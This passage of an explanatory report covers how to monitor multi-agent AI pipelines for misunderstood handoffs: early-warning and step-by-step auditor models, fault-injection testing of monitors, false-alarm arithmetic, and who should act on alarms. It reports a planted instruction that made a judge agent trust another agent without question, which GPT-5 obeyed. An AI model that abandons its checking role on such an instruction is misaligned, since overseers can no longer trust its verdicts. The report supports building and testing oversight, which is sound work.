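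It is suspicious when an agent asks no questions about an ambiguous instruction before doing something it can't undo. Counting questions alone doesn't work, though. Zhu and colleagues studied OneCommon, a collection of dialogues in which two people with overlapping views of some dots had to agree on one of them. The number of questions did not predict whether a pair succeeded, and the pairs that failed hedged more than those that succeeded.

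The monitor therefore needs to estimate how ambiguous the message was, and it can use the independent readings to do so. If the readings point to different suppliers and the search agent asked nobody, the monitor has two reasons to raise an alarm. No study described here has tested that combination, but *AgentAsk* (2025) suggests that people can judge handoffs one at a time. Its annotators labelled the errors in 824 execution logs message by message and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84).

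### Early warnings from answers alone

Pitre and colleagues built a monitor that predicts, after each round of a debate, whether a particular error will begin in the next round. It uses the agents' answers and stated confidence, not their messages. Its 40 features include how many agents changed their answer, how large the majority is and how often an agent has returned to an earlier answer. The prediction comes from a random forest, which averages the results of many small decision trees.

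The researchers used 304 debates, grouped in pairs on the same question, with one right and one wrong result in each pair. Before testing the model on a pair, they trained it without that pair. They compared it with GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the debates from their messages, and with a simple formula that used only the round number, whether the agents disagreed, and how many different answers they had given.

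The table gives the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A monitor scores each case, and lowering its alarm threshold catches more problems but also flags more sound cases. The curve plots the share of problems caught against the share of sound cases flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen problem scores higher than a randomly chosen sound case, with ties counting as half. Suppose two problems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The problem scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means that every problem scores higher than every sound case.

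| Error about to begin | Early-warning model | Simple formula | GPT-4.1 mini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing without checking | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Failing to resolve a disagreement | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Failing to recover after an agent has no answer | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The judge was at a disadvantage because its yes-or-no answers left many cases tied. If a yes-or-no judge flags a share s of the problems and a share a of the sound cases, its AUROC is (1 + s − a) / 2. A judge that flags 60% of the problems and 20% of the sound cases scores 0.70, regardless of its confidence in each answer. A judge that gave probabilities might have done better, as might a newer model.

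For the first two types of error, the simple formula came close to the full model. For the third, a rule that warned whenever an agent had no answer caught more errors than the model (92% against 74%), but a smaller share of its warnings were right (74% against 88%). Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in a few obvious facts about the debate, so a monitor may not need much compute.

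A language model labelled the errors that these monitors had to predict. It labelled one of them, agreement without checking, a second time under nearly the same definition, and the two sets of labels matched in 81.2% of debates. The errors are also failures of group discussion rather than misreadings. A pipeline in which each agent answers once, like the one that bought the valves, has no rounds of discussion to monitor.

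### An auditor at every step

*AgentForesight* describes a model that reads the agents' messages. After each step, the model checks the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that names a step and an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained the model from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on part of a collection of about 2,300 successful and failed runs. They first showed it pairs of runs that were identical up to the decisive error, one ending just before the error and the other just after. They then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

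In tests on runs held back from training, the auditor raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and found the exact step of the error in 59.5% of failed runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best general model in the comparison, found the step in 54.0% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful ones. False alarms add up quickly when an auditor decides at every step. If its mistakes are independent, an auditor that wrongly flags 5% of sound handoffs will interrupt about 40% of sound runs with ten handoffs.

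In one run, a search agent returned the town of Horwich when the right answer was Bolton, and the manager agent accepted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro found nothing wrong. AgentForesight attributed the error to the search agent but placed it two steps too late.

AgentForesight's combined score was 27 to 30 points higher than DeepSeek's on mathematics and programming, but only about 7 points higher on tasks that involved searching for information and using tools (48.7 out of 100 against 41.8). Many of the training and test failures contained planted errors, so part of AgentForesight's success may come from recognising how the errors were planted.

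On the Who&When failures, which were not used to train AgentForesight, it identified the right step in 57.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 did so in 38.1%. However, these percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They would fit 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, perhaps because each rate covers only the failures that that model flagged. If so, the two models identified the right step about the same number of times, and AgentForesight missed more of the failures.

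An auditor can also read an agent's written reasoning, but Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Anthropic is working on tools to read a model's internal activity instead (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026), but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

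### Testing a monitor with planted misunderstandings

A company can't wait for enough real misreadings to test its monitor. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reason for planting faults instead: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) plants 15 types of fault by changing the agents' instructions, rewriting an agent's output before the next agent receives it, or sending messages to the wrong place. Several types resemble the causes of silent misunderstanding. One replaces "sort by revenue descending" with "organize the data appropriately". Others remove a necessary constraint from a plan, or turn "likely" into a definite statement.

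They then measure three rates. Suppose they plant a fault in 100 tasks, and the agents react in 40, correct the fault in 30 of those, and complete the task in 24. The occurrence rate is 40%, the local success rate is 75% (30 of 40), and the final success rate is 60% (24 of 40). The drop from 75% to 60% would show that some corrections came too late or left other damage. To test a separate monitor, you would count its alarms instead of the agents' reactions, and also run it on tasks with no fault.

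Contradictory or vague instructions did some of the worst damage. When given them, MetaGPT, a team of programming agents that work in sequence, solved at most 13.7% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. A system in which one agent criticised another's answers still solved between 16.7% and 40.5%. But some of these tasks could then be solved only by luck, because an agent that is told "appropriately" instead of "revenue descending" can't recover the original meaning without another source.

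One of the faults targets the agent that does the checking. Jia and colleagues told the judge in the criticising system to trust another agent without question, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the judge obeyed, so the system kept 6.3% of its successes. With the weaker DeepSeek V3, the judge often ignored the instruction, so the system kept 70.6%. A test should therefore cover the monitor's instructions as well as the agents'.

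Planted misunderstandings can be easier to detect than natural ones, so tests that use them can overstate how well a monitor works. A model writing from a template may leave odd wording behind, which helped Xu and Gao's simple classifier find planted errors far more often than natural ones. A planted instruction such as "Organize the data appropriately" is also obviously vague, whereas "delivery by Friday" looks complete. Natural misreadings probably cluster around phrases that seem clear to language models, and these may also seem clear to a monitor built on one.

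Testers can avoid some of these problems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests replaying failures from earlier trials as well as altering correct outputs. Testers could also give an agent a mistaken belief and let it write its own message. For example, they could tell the search agent privately that the valve trade uses "delivery" to mean dispatch, and hide that statement from the monitor. The agent would then produce the same "meets_deadline: true" as in a natural misreading.

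Running the same task without the fault also helps. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) saves matching traces of both runs. The fault-free runs should include harmless rewordings, so that a monitor can't succeed just by detecting edited messages.

The tester then has to decide which errors should trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues discarded planted errors that the agents recovered from, and such recoveries are common. In *MASIF* (2026), agents corrected 20.3% of the step-level errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. A coordinator dealt with 9.8%, but other agents repaired only 1.4%. An alarm raised while an agent is still working may therefore come too early, but once an error has passed to the next agent, that agent is unlikely to fix it.

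### How many alarms are real

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if misreadings are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 handoffs contain a misreading, a rate close to the 1.8% of mentions that people misunderstood in the map dialogues. A monitor that detects 80% of the misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of the other handoffs would produce 16 correct flags and 49 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
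|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about 25%. In general, if p is the share of handoffs that contain a misreading, s the share of misreadings that the monitor detects and a the share of sound handoffs that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)

Raising detection from 80% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would increase it to 62%. If the 80% was measured on planted misreadings and the monitor detects only 30% of natural ones, then with false alarms still at 5%, only 6 of 55 alarms (about 11%) would be real.

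The same arithmetic applies to the monitors above. When the early-warning model warned of agreement without checking, it was right 60% of the time, but that error occurred in 44% of the test debates. The published figures imply that it also wrongly warned about 36% of the debates without the error. If the error occurred in only 1% of debates, about 2% of its warnings would be right. The AUROC would still be 0.75, because it doesn't depend on how common the error is.

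Suppose 2% of runs go wrong, and a step-by-step auditor's alarm counts as real only if it identifies the exact step where the run went wrong. About a third of AgentForesight's alarms would then be real, compared with one in 40 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their detection rates differ by less than six percentage points, so nearly all of this difference comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro's higher rate of false alarms.

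A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. However, about seven of the 20 misreadings would then go undetected, up from four. In practice, both monitors are likely to flag some of the same odd but harmless messages, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

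### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm that is right a quarter of the time can still be very useful if responding to it is inexpensive. If responding to a real problem prevents a $4,300 loss, it is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $1,060 per alarm (16/65 × $4,300). It makes sense to ask 65 short questions to prevent 16 late deliveries, but not to cancel every flagged order.

The right response depends on what caused the alarm:

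- **A question** suits a specific ambiguity. If the readings differ over dispatch and arrival, the pipeline should ask the buyer which one the deadline refers to, and not whether the order looks right.
- **A rerun** suits an agent that lacked information or gave unstable answers. It should start from the principal's original words and leave out the suspect result. Running the search agent again on the same phrase would probably just repeat the misreading.
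- **A pause** suits any alarm shortly before a step that can't be undone. Other work can continue while the purchasing agent waits.
- **A person** should decide when the sources conflict, when nobody the agents can reach knows the answer, or when a mistake would do serious harm.

These can happen in sequence. The purchasing agent pauses, the planner looks for the repair date, and a person sees the order only if the planner can't find the date. That person should see the buyer's words, the competing interpretations and what each would lead to, because with only a risk score they would have to repeat the whole investigation.

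AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automated safeguards or human review. Pitre and colleagues propose matching the response to the predicted error, such as checking the evidence before agents settle on an answer, or asking again after an agent has no answer. Their experiment tested the predictions but not whether these responses improve the result. A company could test that by responding to a random half of its low-risk alarms and comparing the outcomes with those of the other half.

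### When agents belong to different organisations

When one company runs all the agents, its monitor can read every agent's context. If the planner belongs to the buyer's company and the search agent to an online marketplace, neither company will normally let the other read its agent's context. Both can see the messages between the agents, but how the search agent interpreted "delivery" may appear only in the marketplace's records.

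Each organisation could instead produce a reading from its own agent's context and share only the resulting actions. The buyer's side would send "the valves reach the site by 17:00 on Friday", and the marketplace would send "the valves leave the supplier by 17:00 on Friday". Either side, or a third party, could run a program that finds the difference without seeing the buyer's repair schedule or the marketplace's supplier files. The map experiment gives this some support, since each of its readings used only one map. But a single model made both readings, and neither side had a reason to mislead the other.

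The marketplace earns money when the sale goes through, so the buyer shouldn't rely on it to report a problem. Whoever bears the loss should be able to pause the order, so the buyer's company should run the last comparison before its own money moves. Both sides should keep their messages and restatements, with a record of where each came from, so that they can trace a late delivery to the handoff that caused it. If the marketplace won't say what it has promised to do by Friday, the buyer's monitor can treat that as a reason to hold the order.
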